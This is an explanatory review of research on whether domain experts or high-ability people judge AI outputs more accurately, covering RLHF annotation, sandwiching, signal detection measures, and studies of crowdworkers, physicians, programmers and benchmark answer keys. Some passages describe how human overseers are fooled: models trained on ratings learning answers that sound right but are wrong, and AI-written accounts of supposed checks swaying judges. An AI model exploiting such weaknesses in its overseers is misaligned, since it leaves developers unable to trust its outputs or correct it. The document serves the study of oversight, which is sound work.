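# Do expert or high-ability people judge AI outputs more accurately?

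## What human judges do in AI oversight, and how their accuracy is measured

In human oversight of AI, people check, rate or approve what AI systems produce. A judge is whoever decides whether an output is correct or which of two outputs is better, usually a person but sometimes a second AI model. Developers use these judgments to train their systems and to decide whether a system is fit for release, so a judge's mistakes can lead to mistakes by the system. An obvious remedy is to use judges who are specialists in the subject or who reason unusually well. Whether this works is an empirical question within scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems whose work the supervisor could not reliably check unaided.

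### From a verdict to a trained model

Human judgments shape a model mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) divides it into four steps. First, annotators rank several outputs of a language model by some criterion, such as which is least harmful. If more than one annotator ranked the same outputs, the developer then combines the rankings, for instance by majority. Next, a second model, called the reward model, learns from the rankings to score any output. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model to produce outputs with higher scores. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on annotators' preferences. Annotators see only a small fraction of what a model can write, and training extends their judgments, including their errors, to the rest.

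In *AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) find human judgements at every stage: people curate the training data, state preferences, audit finished systems and monitor them in use. If another AI does the checking, a person still has to check that AI. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that oversight today still "bottoms out in human judgement".

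Some verdicts can't be accurate or inaccurate. Coyne points out that annotators sometimes only extend the developer's preferences to new cases, and sometimes represent the public and have a say because of who they are. Accuracy is the right standard when annotators supply evidence about a fact, such as whether a proof is valid, and only then does it make sense to look for annotators with better credentials.

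Factual questions become harder for human judges as AI systems improve. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) list reasons why people may answer a direct question wrongly. People are biased, they may lack the relevant knowledge (judging whether an injury amounts to malpractice takes both medicine and law), and some questions need more reasoning than a person can do in the time available. More capable AI makes the last two problems worse. AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* gives the example of a model that writes code for people who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. Shi and colleagues also observe that each generation of models produces longer and more complex outputs, while raters' time and attention do not increase.

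A system that learns from human verdicts learns what people approve of, which includes some answers that sound right but are wrong in ways that are hard to spot. Irving and Askell stress that the system need not intend to deceive, since it might have no notion of truth apart from what people rate as best.

Voudouris and colleagues sort the limits on human supervision into five bottlenecks:

- bias, and verdicts that shift with the context in which someone asks for them
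- disagreement between people about what is valuable
- low throughput, since a person can attend to only so many outputs
- difficulty in working out what would have happened otherwise
- expertise-limited verification, where the judge does not know enough to check the work

Hiring specialists directly addresses the problem of judges who lack the expertise to check an AI's output. It probably also reduces the number of outputs that can be judged, because specialists are scarce. Subject knowledge can't settle disagreements about values, and whether knowledge or intelligence protects against bias is much less clear than people tend to assume.

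### Seven questions about judges

Irving and Askell wrote with one procedure in mind, debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. Language models of 2019 could not yet argue well enough to try it, so they proposed experiments with people in all three roles. They set out seven questions for social scientists, most of which apply to any method that learns from human judgement:

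1. How good are people by default? The test case is someone picked at random, with no training.
2. Can we tell good judges from bad? One might compare a judge's verdicts with those of other judges, of people who had more time, or of experts. A useful filter would work without an answer key, but nobody can find out whether it works without one.
3. Does the skill carry over from one subject to another? If it does not, a good record on today's questions says little about the unfamiliar arguments of a more capable AI.
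4. Can training improve it? Candidates include practice, instruction against known biases, and argument mapping, which means drawing out how claims support one another.
5. What kinds of question do people answer well? Stating probabilities as frequencies may reduce some biases, for example.
6. Can restrictions on the debate make it easier to judge? Calm, factual statements might help, though Irving and Askell allowed that the opposite could be true.
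7. Do people judge better together? A majority vote can turn weakly good judgements into strong ones, and by the same arithmetic turns weakly bad ones into worse.

They were encouraged by "superforecasters", amateurs who predict world events better than many professionals, and conjectured that debate would help only judges above some threshold of ability.

Whether a judge's ability carries over from one subject to another depends on the kind of ability. Domain expertise is knowledge and practice in the subject of the output. Cognitive ability is general reasoning ability as standard tests measure it, whatever the subject. Judging skill is the ability to tell sound arguments from unsound ones. Irving and Askell argued that the ability to judge is different from knowledge, and that expertise often doesn't transfer between subjects, while skill at evaluating arguments might.

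Suppose a pharmacist with twenty years' experience reviews an AI's answer about taking two drugs together. The answer cites a real study in which patients on both drugs had fewer heart attacks, and concludes that the combination prevents them. She recognises every fact and approves the answer without asking whether doctors gave the combination mainly to healthier patients. She has domain expertise but, in this case, lacks judging skill. A magistrate who knows no pharmacology might well have asked that question, but would have missed a wrong dose in the next paragraph. A high score on a reasoning test doesn't guarantee that a person would catch either problem.

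The claim that experts judge better can mean several things, and evidence for one meaning is not evidence for the others. Irving and Askell cite work in which domain expertise reduces bias, but warn in the same footnote that expert political forecasters may do worse than non-experts.

### Accuracy and agreement

Accuracy is the share of a judge's verdicts that match the correct answer (the ground truth), which the experimenter knows from a source other than that judge. Agreement is the share that match someone else's verdicts. The two are easy to confuse because both are calculated by comparing two sets of labels and counting the matches.

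Coyne describes the two usual checks on annotators: comparing their labels with "gold" labels written by the developer, and measuring how much they agree with each other. Neither measures accuracy on its own. Annotators can agree and all be wrong, and matching the developer's labels shows that they have learned the developer's opinion, which may itself be wrong.

A single published figure can mix both kinds. Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 items, in areas such as factual claims, deception and unsafe actions by AI agents. When three raters voted without AI help, their answer matched the reference on 62.5% of items, compared with 65.3% for Anthropic's Sonnet model. The researchers required at least 90% of a dataset's labels to be right and the labels to be backed by experts or curated answer keys. But 800 of the items ask which of two replies a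 participant in an earlier conversation preferred. On those items, an answer counts as correct if it matches the preference of that participant, who had seen more of the conversation than the raters did.

The near-tie also doesn't show how people compare with AI in general, because the researchers included only tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%. On 12.7% of all the items, the unassisted raters were right and Sonnet was wrong, so they caught more than a third of its errors. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues therefore overgeneralize when they write, in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* (a 2026 workshop proposal), that people who give feedback can no longer evaluate whether AI outputs are correct.

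Agreement with an answer key is a seriously flawed measure of accuracy when experts both write the key and are the judges being tested. Suppose specialists label 100 items and get 10 wrong because of a misconception common in their field. A specialist judge with the same training repeats all ten mistakes and scores 100%, while an outsider who gets every item right scores 90%. The experimenter would report that expertise improves judgement, even though the outsider judged these items more accurately, and could not detect the error from the data.

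Where experts disagree, there may be no usable answer key for scoring judges. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe "fuzzy" research tasks, which lack clear evaluation criteria and which people systematically misjudge. One example is deciding how much evidence a given experiment provides about whether an AI system is scheming. They note that current oversight procedures assume a single person can answer such questions clearly and correctly, although experts are likely to disagree on some of them.

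Researchers can measure judges' accuracy without relying on expert opinion by establishing the correct answers another way. Irving and Askell recommended starting with simple, verifiable subjects where the experimenter knows the answer and the judge does not. In their prototype, two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue over which it is, while the judge sees only their claims, the rectangles they draw, and a single pixel that each reveals at the end. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) wrote restaurant recommendations that either met all of a user's criteria or deliberately broke exactly one.

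A judge's accuracy can only be measured on questions whose answers somebody can check, which makes the tests less realistic. Irving and Askell observed that if a source of truth existed for the questions that matter most, developers would train on it directly and would not need the judge. Researchers hope that the measured accuracy also holds for questions nobody can check.

### Sandwiching

Experts can still supply the reference where they know more than the AI. Sandwiching, a design that Cotra proposed in 2021, uses a task on which the model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model, without help from the experts, until they are convinced that they have succeeded. The experts then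 evaluate the result. If it falls short, the researchers revise the method and the non-experts start again.

The non-experts are in the position everyone would be in if an AI were better than any human, when nobody could fill the experts' role. The aim is a method reliable enough that non-experts using it succeed on the first attempt, without anyone checking afterwards.

Bowman and colleagues simplified the design for their experiment. Participants could only chat with the model, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. One task used specialised exam questions. The other used questions about a story of about 5,000 words, with five minutes to answer. They hired five people for each task but excluded one from each group for performing far too well. Without the model's help, the person excluded from the exam task scored 84%, compared with 57% for the other four. The person excluded from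 the story task scored 89%, compared with 49% for the others.

Leaving the two people out was reasonable, because sandwiching needs participants who lack something that the model has. But the design then keeps the judge's ability low and varies only the procedure, so it can show whether a procedure helps people who know too little, but not whether it would have been better to hire different people. Two exclusions are weak evidence, but they suggest that recruits from the same firm may differ very widely.

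### Discrimination and leniency

Even with a perfect answer key, a single accuracy score doesn't show whether a judge can tell right answers from wrong ones. A judge who accepts or rejects each AI answer in a batch can score well by spotting the wrong answers, or by accepting nearly everything when most of the answers are right.

Signal detection theory separates the two. It supposes that each answer gives the judge some impression of soundness, that the impressions from correct and from wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width, and that she accepts anything above a cut-off. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines it. Leniency is a matter of where the cut-off lies, and the criterion c measures it. If H is the share of correct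 answers that the judge accepts and F the share of wrong ones (her false acceptances), then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve: z(0.9) is about 1.28, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.2) is about −0.84. A negative c means a lenient judge.

| Judge | Accepts of correct answers | Accepts of wrong answers | d′ | c | Accuracy if half the answers are correct | Accuracy if 90% are correct |
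|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% | 1.28 | −0.64 | 70% | 86% |
| B | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 | 85% | 89% |
| C | 74% | 26% | about 1.28 | 0 | 74% | 74% |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | none | – | 50% | 90% |

A and B approve correct answers at the same rate, but B is much better at spotting wrong ones. When half of the answers are correct, about 36% of the answers A approves are wrong, compared with 18% for B. A and C are equally good at telling correct answers from wrong ones and differ only in how readily they approve answers. If 90% of the answers are correct, a judge who approves everything is more accurate than all three but catches no errors. This last case is the most worrying because people stop checking AI systems that are mostly right.

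Leniency, meaning a tendency to accept the AI's output, can improve results. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models people who decide whether to take an AI's advice, and finds that leniency helps when the AI is more accurate than the person. In the same model, a neutral cut-off is best when the two are about equally accurate.

But the cut-off can move for bad reasons. Chen and colleagues had five AI models judge restaurant recommendations, and varied the account of the work behind each one from none to a long list of supposed checks. All five kept catching nearly every error. But as the accounts grew more detailed, the most susceptible judge went from wrongly rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to rejecting 96%, without getting better at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones. The experiment did not test human judges, or hidden errors, since the evidence against each wrong recommendation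 was always in view. Papers also differ in the sign they give c, the measure of the cut-off. Chen and colleagues count a rejected error as a hit, so in their paper a negative c means a readiness to reject.

### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

Groups of judges also differ in how much their members' mistakes overlap. Random errors vary from judge to judge, such as when one skips a line and another misreads a number. Systematic errors are mistakes that most judges make on the same items, such as preferring the more confident of two answers. If three judges each get 30% of items wrong independently, their majority vote is right about 78% of the time. If they all get the same 30% wrong, the majority is right 70% of the time, and adding more judges who make the same mistakes doesn't improve it.

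Differences in panel size can distort a comparison between groups of judges. Shi and colleagues found that one of their unassisted groups had about seven responses per question, some left over from earlier data collection, while the groups with AI help had about three. The larger panel's votes were more accurate because of its size, and this reversed the apparent effect of AI help until they removed the older data.

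AISI's agenda focuses on systematic error, and one remedy it proposes studying is giving more weight to confident verdicts. This can help only if judges tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. The usual test of confidence is calibration, which means that about 70% of the verdicts a judge gives with 70% confidence should be right. But a judge who reports 70% confidence in every verdict and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, even though their confidence doesn't help identify which verdicts are wrong.

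Shi and colleagues therefore measured separately how well confidence distinguishes right verdicts from wrong ones. Their measure is how often a randomly chosen right verdict came with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 50% by chance. It was 73% for Sonnet's stated confidence and 64% for the human committees, whose confidence was measured by agreement among the raters.

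## Experts and non-experts compared as judges of AI outputs

*GPQA* (2023) is the best-known measure of how far specialists outperform clever outsiders. Rein and colleagues had specialists write hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options, so guessing would score 25% on average. Other specialists, who held or were studying for a doctorate in the same field, answered 65% correctly. Highly skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, although they had unrestricted web access and spent more than half an hour on the average question.

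Some of this gap is by design, since Rein and colleagues paid question writers a bonus when outsiders got a question wrong. The experiment measured how well people answered questions themselves. Nobody had to decide whether an AI's answer was right, and a person can be much better or worse at that than at finding the answer alone.

Judging an answer can be easier than producing one because the answer comes with reasoning, and one broken step is enough to reject the argument. Someone who couldn't predict the product of a chemical reaction may still notice that a carbon atom is missing from one line to the next. Judging can also be harder, because a chemist who would have found the right product on her own may not work the problem if she is given an answer that looks plausible. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that doctors who receive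 AI advice sometimes adopt its mistakes. So GPQA is a reason to expect specialists to judge better in these subjects, but it doesn't measure whether they do.

### Factual errors in confident prose

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) compared their own judgments of AI text with those of crowdworkers. The crowdworkers were native English speakers with perfect approval records on Prolific, a recruitment site. They read news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers, and marked whether each contained various kinds of error, including factual ones. The instructions told them to look things up on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned £0.60 for each pair of responses, at a median rate of over £13 an hour, which implies that a typical pair took less than three minutes.

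The researchers also told the models to write some responses in a cautious tone and others in an authoritative one. The crowdworkers did not see these instructions.

| Tone of the response | Crowdworkers reporting a factual error | Authors reporting a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the tone became more assertive, the authors found more errors and the crowdworkers found fewer. Even if every error that the crowdworkers reported was real, they caught only about a tenth of those in the authoritative responses. (This is rough, because the authors checked a sample of 300 responses for each type of error and the crowdworkers rated a larger set.)

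A developer who relied on agreement between annotators would probably have missed the problem. In an earlier round of the study, which did not vary tone, the crowdworkers' agreement about factual errors was 0.64, where 1 is perfect. Hosking and colleagues call this good. But people who seldom report errors will agree most of the time, whether or not there are errors.

The "experts" in the table were the researchers themselves, who had no special knowledge of the products or news stories. They knew the hypothesis, and they concede that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. They also say they checked the responses carefully, which the crowdworkers could hardly do in three minutes for two responses. The gap may therefore reflect a difference in effort more than in skill. The researchers did not test this by paying some crowdworkers to spend twenty minutes.

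### Recognising text written by AI

Experience made a far larger difference in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), by Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer. Nine freelancers read articles of under 1,000 words, decided whether a person or a language model had written each one, and explained each decision in a paragraph. Judging by their pay, they spent four to eight minutes on each article. Half the articles came from American newspapers and magazines, and a model had written the other half under the same titles. The researchers knew where each article came from, so the correct answers did not depend on anyone's opinion.

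Four of the annotators rarely or never used language models, or did not use them for writing. They labelled 57% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones as AI-written. The other five often used the models for writing and editing, and they labelled 93% of the AI articles and about 4% of the human ones as AI-written. The d′ score, which measures how well annotators told the two kinds of article apart, was about 0.1 for the first group and 3.2 for the second. Although the first group was close to guessing, they rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5, compared with 4.4 for the second group.

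Five people is a small group, but the way the researchers found them makes the result more convincing. Only one of the first five recruits did well. The researchers then looked for four more people with similar habits, and all four did about as well on the same articles. If they had tested many people and kept the top scorers, luck could explain more of the result. The researchers can't separate the effect of experience with language models from that of skill with prose, since people who edit text for a living may have both.

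The less experienced annotators missed clues and also shared false beliefs, for instance that unusual words are a sign of AI or that people write more grammatically than models do.

The experts' skill mostly carried over to new models. One of the five, however, detected between 87% and 100% of AI articles in the first three tests but only 17% of those by OpenAI's o1-pro, a newer reasoning model, and none of the o1-pro articles written to sound human. This annotator had relied too heavily on informality as a sign of a human author. A single model release can therefore make an expert's record out of date, and the expert may not notice. A majority vote of the five was still wrong on only one of 300 articles.

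Russell and colleagues chose articles that need no specialised knowledge, and participants didn't have to judge whether the contents were true. The expertise that helped was familiarity with AI writing, which is different from knowing an article's subject.

### Doctors, lawyers, programmers and writers

Comparisons of experts and non-experts are more common in medicine than in other professions. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had a language model answer 150 patients' questions from an online health service, and four physicians graded the answers for accuracy. About a hundred members of the public then rated a selection of answers without knowing who had written each one. They rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as answers from real doctors, and many said they would follow the advice.

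That is worrying, but it doesn't show exactly how much worse laypeople judge. An answer could fall into the low-accuracy group because three physicians said "maybe" and one said "yes", so the group was not limited to wrong answers. The physicians also supplied the answer key, so any disagreement with them counted against the public. The physicians had biases too, rating AI answers higher when they did not know the source.

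A smaller comparison suggests that the relation between lay and expert opinion depends on the chatbot, though it had too few raters to be conclusive. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople and five physicians rated the same medical answers. Laypeople found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when the physicians rated them more accurate and complete. With Gemini, laypeople tended to trust the answers that the physicians considered more accurate.

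The choice of human raters also affects how reliable an AI judge appears. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024) compared a language model's verdicts with those of laypeople and of specialists in dietetics and mental health. Laypeople agreed with the model 80% of the time, significantly more often than the specialists did. Telling the model to act as an expert increased its agreement with the specialists and reduced its agreement with laypeople to 76%. A developer who checks an AI judge against laypeople may therefore find higher agreement than a check against specialists would show.

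In law, *Objection Overruled!* (2024) found that laypeople were more willing to act on a language model's advice than on a lawyer's when they did not know the source. One explanation it offers is that people mistook complex language for a sign of quality. However, being willing to act on advice is different from judging it accurate, and the study used one-paragraph answers, which lawyers don't normally give.

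*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) tested how well 86 Python programmers could judge AI-written assertions, which are lines of code stating what must be true when a program runs. They were right about 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and they felt about equally confident in both cases. If each answer was a simple accept or reject, they accepted just over half of the incorrect assertions, and their d′ was about 0.6, half that of judge A in the earlier table. Low-quality explanations made them more confident and, in some assessments, less accurate. The experiment had no comparison group of non-programmers, who might have done worse.

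More experienced programmers may rate AI outputs lower without judging them more accurately. In *Exploring the Potential and Limitations of Large Language Models* (2025), programmers rated AI explanations of bugs. Those with three years' experience gave lower ratings on all five scales than those with one year. The paper attributes this to critical thinking that develops with practice. That could be right, but a group that gives lower ratings on every scale might only be applying a stricter standard.

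Experts and the public can reach opposite verdicts on literary writing, and there is no answer key to check them against. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) had 28 readers with Master of Fine Arts training and 516 other college-educated readers compare passages by people and by AI. When the models worked from a prompt alone, the trained readers preferred the human writing by odds of about eight to one, while the general readers preferred the AI writing. The trained readers also agreed with each other moderately well about quality (0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), while the general readers barely agreed (0.08). This agreement shows that the trained readers share a standard, but not that they are more accurate, so a developer has to decide whether the model should meet that standard.

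### How often experts agree

If experts judged accurately, they would agree with one another, at least on questions that have a right answer. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests this under unusually favourable conditions. It presents an OpenAI benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, including legal, engineering and nursing work. Professionals in the relevant occupation compared human and model outputs without being told which was which. They had to have at least four years' experience and pass an interview and a quiz, and they spent more than an hour on each comparison on average.

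They agreed 71% of the time. To calculate this, Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict 0, 0.5 or 1, with the middle value for a tie. For two graders' scores H₁ and H₂ on the same piece of work,

agreement = the average of 1 − |H₁ − H₂|,

so a tie against a win counts as half agreement. Two graders who tossed coins would score 50%.

Agreement of 71% would imply that each grader is right about 82% of the time, if every comparison has a right answer, there are no ties, and each grader is right with the same probability p, independently of the other. The graders agree when both are right or both are wrong, so p² + (1 − p)² = 0.71, which gives p ≈ 0.82. If the graders share some misconceptions, their true accuracy could be lower with the same level of agreement. Some disagreements will also have been about taste, since the graders considered style and formatting, and in those cases neither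 grader need be wrong.

GDPval's automated grader, based on GPT-5, agreed with the professionals 66% of the time, only five percentage points less than they agreed with one another. Patwardhan and colleagues report that both rates were highest for the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a human's, so expert agreement may fall as AI systems improve.

HealthBench, another OpenAI benchmark, shows something similar in medicine. Physicians read a chatbot's reply and say whether it meets a written criterion. Its developers reported agreement of 55% to 75%, both between physicians and between physicians and a grading model. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) reanalysed 60,896 of these verdicts, from 186 physicians. At least one physician dissented in 22.5% of cases, most of which had only two graders. Much of the agreement could be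 due to chance, because physicians said the criterion was met 77% of the time, and two people who said yes at random at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases.

Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven physicians whose grading was unusual, and disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Physicians differed little in overall leniency but disagreed about particular cases, especially borderline ones. Some of that last pattern is automatic, because a reply that nearly everyone passes leaves little room for disagreement. Missing information also seems to matter, though it accounts for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. When a patient's message was ambiguous or left out something relevant, the odds of a split were about two and a half times as high as for a clear message, whereas real medical uncertainty made no difference.

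Borgohain and Mariathas also found no effect of physicians grading within their own specialty. This comparison is the closest these data come to a test of domain expertise, but the data did not include the physicians' specialties. The researchers inferred them from the cases each physician graded, and they warn that they could have missed a real effect.

When experts disagree this much, it is hard to treat any one expert's label as the truth. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), three of the authors acted as the experts and rated conversations for empathy, including a professor who has led hundreds of workshops on the subject. They sometimes disagreed, so the paper compares how closely crowdworkers and models match the experts' median with how closely the experts match each other, which is a fairer test than scoring against one expert.

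### Can experts find the mistake?

A judge can correctly reject an answer but be mistaken about what is wrong with it. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), published at the AI conference AAAI, provides five datasets that make it possible to check for this. They contain long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban (an invented language with a strict grammar). Experts have confirmed that each solution is correct or recorded where it goes wrong. A judge first says whether the solution, or a sentence in it, is correct, and then describes any error. Claude, Anthropic's model, decides whether that description matches the expert's.

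The score for the first verdict is F1, which combines the share of accepted solutions that are correct with the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts. F1 depends heavily on how many of the solutions in the set are correct, so the table also gives the score for accepting every solution.

| Material (human judge, where stated) | Human F1 | F1 from accepting everything | Best model's F1 | Errors identified: human | Errors identified: best model |
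|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam solutions (one clinician) | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.94 | 34% | 80% |
| Arguments about whether code is correct | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 60% | 77% |
| US law | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 59% | 82% |
| Lojban (one expert) | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 87% | 87% |
| Surgery (majority of three clinicians) | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 85% | 82% |

In the medical rows, the three clinicians and the single clinician judged different material, so the gap between their scores doesn't show that three clinicians are far better than one. About three quarters of the surgical sentences the three judged were correct, so accepting every sentence would have scored 0.87. The single clinician had a harder set, in which most solutions were wrong and the questions had been selected adversarially. Even allowing for that, the single clinician's 0.55 is a poor result for a professional, and Recchia and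 colleagues suggest that several clinicians might have done better.

In law and programming, experts could usually tell that something was wrong but described the recorded error only about 60% of the time. Some of their answers may have been counted as misses only because they described the same mistake differently. The hardest items were arguments that reached the right verdict about a program for the wrong reasons. Experts identified the flaw in 26% of these, and the best model did so in 40%. Such errors are a particular problem for oversight because there is no wrong conclusion to make the judge suspicious.

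The comparison slightly favors the models, because the table reports the best of eight models on each dataset, chosen after the results were known. FindTheFlaws also has no non-expert judges and no human baseline for mathematics, so it can't show how much the experts' training helped.

### Mistakes in the answer key

Experts also write the questions used to test people and models, and a surprising number of these are faulty, even in mathematics, where one would expect expert answers to be most reliable. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems run by Epoch AI, a research organisation. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which addressed errors in 42% of all the problems.

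Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult questions submitted by specialists in many fields, had a similar problem. In 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI for science, reported that published research directly contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. It partly blamed the review process, which did not require reviewers to fully verify an answer if doing so would take more than five minutes. The exam's organisers later estimated a lower share.

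Carelessness is probably not the whole explanation. Test makers often keep only questions on which AI models' answers don't match the answer key, and a question with a wrong key passes that filter easily. Suppose that 5% of submitted questions have a wrong key and that models correctly answer 70% of the sound ones. Out of 100 questions, the filter keeps about 28 of the 95 sound ones and all 5 of the faulty ones. The filter alone has raised the share with a wrong key from 5% to about 15%.

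FindTheFlaws offers some support for this. Its experts accepted as reliable only 222 of 319 samples based on adversarially chosen medical questions, compared with 382 of 396 samples based on GPQA. This pattern fits the arithmetic, although the two sets also differ in other ways. It also means that the answer key is least trustworthy on the hardest questions, where expert judges should have the greatest advantage.

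### Researchers judging AI-written research

Open-ended research has no answer key, so Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tried to find the best possible judges. They took the research questions from two papers that were not yet public and gave each to an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use. The people who had spent months on the original papers then reviewed the agents' work as if it had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

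Both papers failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6, and the reviewers rated their confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5. They criticised arbitrary choices of data, conclusions that did not follow from the experiments, and prose that obscured what the agent had done. One reviewer called it "a huge leap" to go from a few failed tests to a general negative conclusion.

The reviewers were co-authors of the study and knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also already answered the same questions themselves, which might have biased them against a different approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge these problems but argue that the papers were too poor for bias to explain the result. They are probably right, since both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which anyone could have checked, and the agents' own AI reviewers never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision.

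Those AI reviews made many of the same criticisms as the human experts, who differed mainly in which ones they prioritized. The experts considered the hand-picked data a nearly fatal flaw, whereas the AI reviews listed it alongside many minor complaints, and the agents responded by adding caveats. If this holds more widely, expert judges' advantage may come more from knowing which flaws matter than from spotting them.

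Two rejected papers can't establish that, however. Kirgis and colleagues note that the AI reviewers might reject everything, and the same could be true of the human experts, who had no good AI-written paper to accept. Ordinary conference reviewers are inconsistent. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Authors who know the question intimately might do better, but they can review very few papers, and only on questions they have already worked on.

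### When expertise helped

Russell and colleagues' annotators had the clearest advantage, and they had experience with exactly what they had to detect. The programmers who checked assertions and the clinician who reviewed exam solutions benefited much less from their more general qualifications. So "expert" may be too broad a category for choosing judges. A cardiologist who has spent a year correcting a chatbot's answers about heart drugs might judge its next answer better than a more eminent colleague who hasn't, though none of these experiments tested that directly.

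The time spent judging could explain much of the apparent effect of expertise. GDPval's professionals spent over an hour per comparison, while Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers spent less than three minutes per pair of responses. But GPQA's non-experts had plenty of time and still scored little better than chance, which suggests that time can't replace knowledge when people have to find the answer alone. Extra time might help more when an AI has already set out an argument to check.

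A cleaner experiment would give specialists and outsiders the same AI outputs, with equal time and tools, and score both against an answer key that neither group wrote. Russell and colleagues come closest, but they tested whether people could tell who wrote the text. For the correctness of mathematical proofs, legal advice and safety research, the studies above lack either a comparison with laypeople or an independent answer key. They also don't show how well specialists judge an output that spans several fields, when each can judge only a part.

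Even if experts judged better than non-experts in a fair comparison, the reason could be their knowledge of the subject, their general ability, or both. People with doctorates or long professional training probably score higher than average on reasoning tests.

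## Whether more able judges are less biased

People who reason well make fewer mistakes on many kinds of problem. They are also less prone to some biases, though usually only a little, while for other biases ability makes almost no difference. How much ability helps probably depends on what a person has to do to avoid the mistake.

In *What intelligence tests miss*, Stanovich and West (2014) describe a virus that infects one person in 1,000. A test always detects it, but also comes back positive for 5% of people who don't have it. If someone picked at random tests positive, how likely is it that they have the virus? The most common answer is 95%, but the correct answer is about 2%, because among 1,000 people there is one real infection and about 50 false alarms.

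To reject an AI's answer of 95%, a judge has to notice that a plausible number may be wrong. She also has to know that the rarity of the virus matters, and then do the calculation without falling back on the first number that came to mind.

General ability helps people most with completing the reasoning a problem requires. In *Do Smart People Have Better Intuitions?*, Thompson and colleagues (2018) explain that overturning a first answer takes mental capacity, because a person must suppress that answer, picture the problem differently and work through the right logical or numerical steps. People must also be willing to make the effort, and measures of thinking style, like measures of ability, predict performance on many reasoning tasks.

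Whether people know the rule depends largely on their education, but very able people can fail, like everyone else, to notice when they need it. Stanovich and West give the example of a bat and a ball that cost £1.10 together, where the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard said that the ball costs 10 pence. They could surely have worked out the correct answer, 5 pence, if they had thought to check.

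So ability should matter when something prompts people to doubt their first answer. Without such a prompt, able and less able people make the same mistake, so intelligence test scores can't predict who will make it.

*Do Smart People Have Better Intuitions?* complicates this account. Participants solved problems in which statistics or logic conflicted with their beliefs. High-capacity people were better at judging by the statistics than by belief, even with a deadline, while low-capacity people were better at judging by belief. The statistics may have come to mind first for the high-capacity group, which would leave them nothing to override. If so, a judge who knows a rule well enough may not need to stop and think.

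### Which biases fall with ability

Stanovich and West (2008), in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, ran seven studies in which many of the best-known biases did not correlate with cognitive ability. In a further experiment, more able people tended to avoid several other biases. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, tested 404 Canadian and American adults for six biases and measured their ability with a short reasoning test.

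| Bias | What it means | Smaller in more able people? (Stanovich and West, 2008) | Smaller in more able people? (Mandel and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief bias | Accepting a bad argument because its conclusion is believable | Yes | Yes |
| Denominator neglect | Preferring 8 chances in 100 to 1 chance in 10 | Yes | – |
| Anchoring | Letting an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it | No | Yes |
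| Outcome bias | Judging a decision by how it happened to turn out | No | Yes |
| Conjunction fallacy | Thinking that two things together are likelier than one of them alone | No | No |
| Framing | Choosing differently when the same option sounds like a loss | No | – |
| Myside bias | Treating evidence more kindly when it favours one's own view | No | – |
| Halo effect | Letting one good quality colour the judgement of others | – | No |

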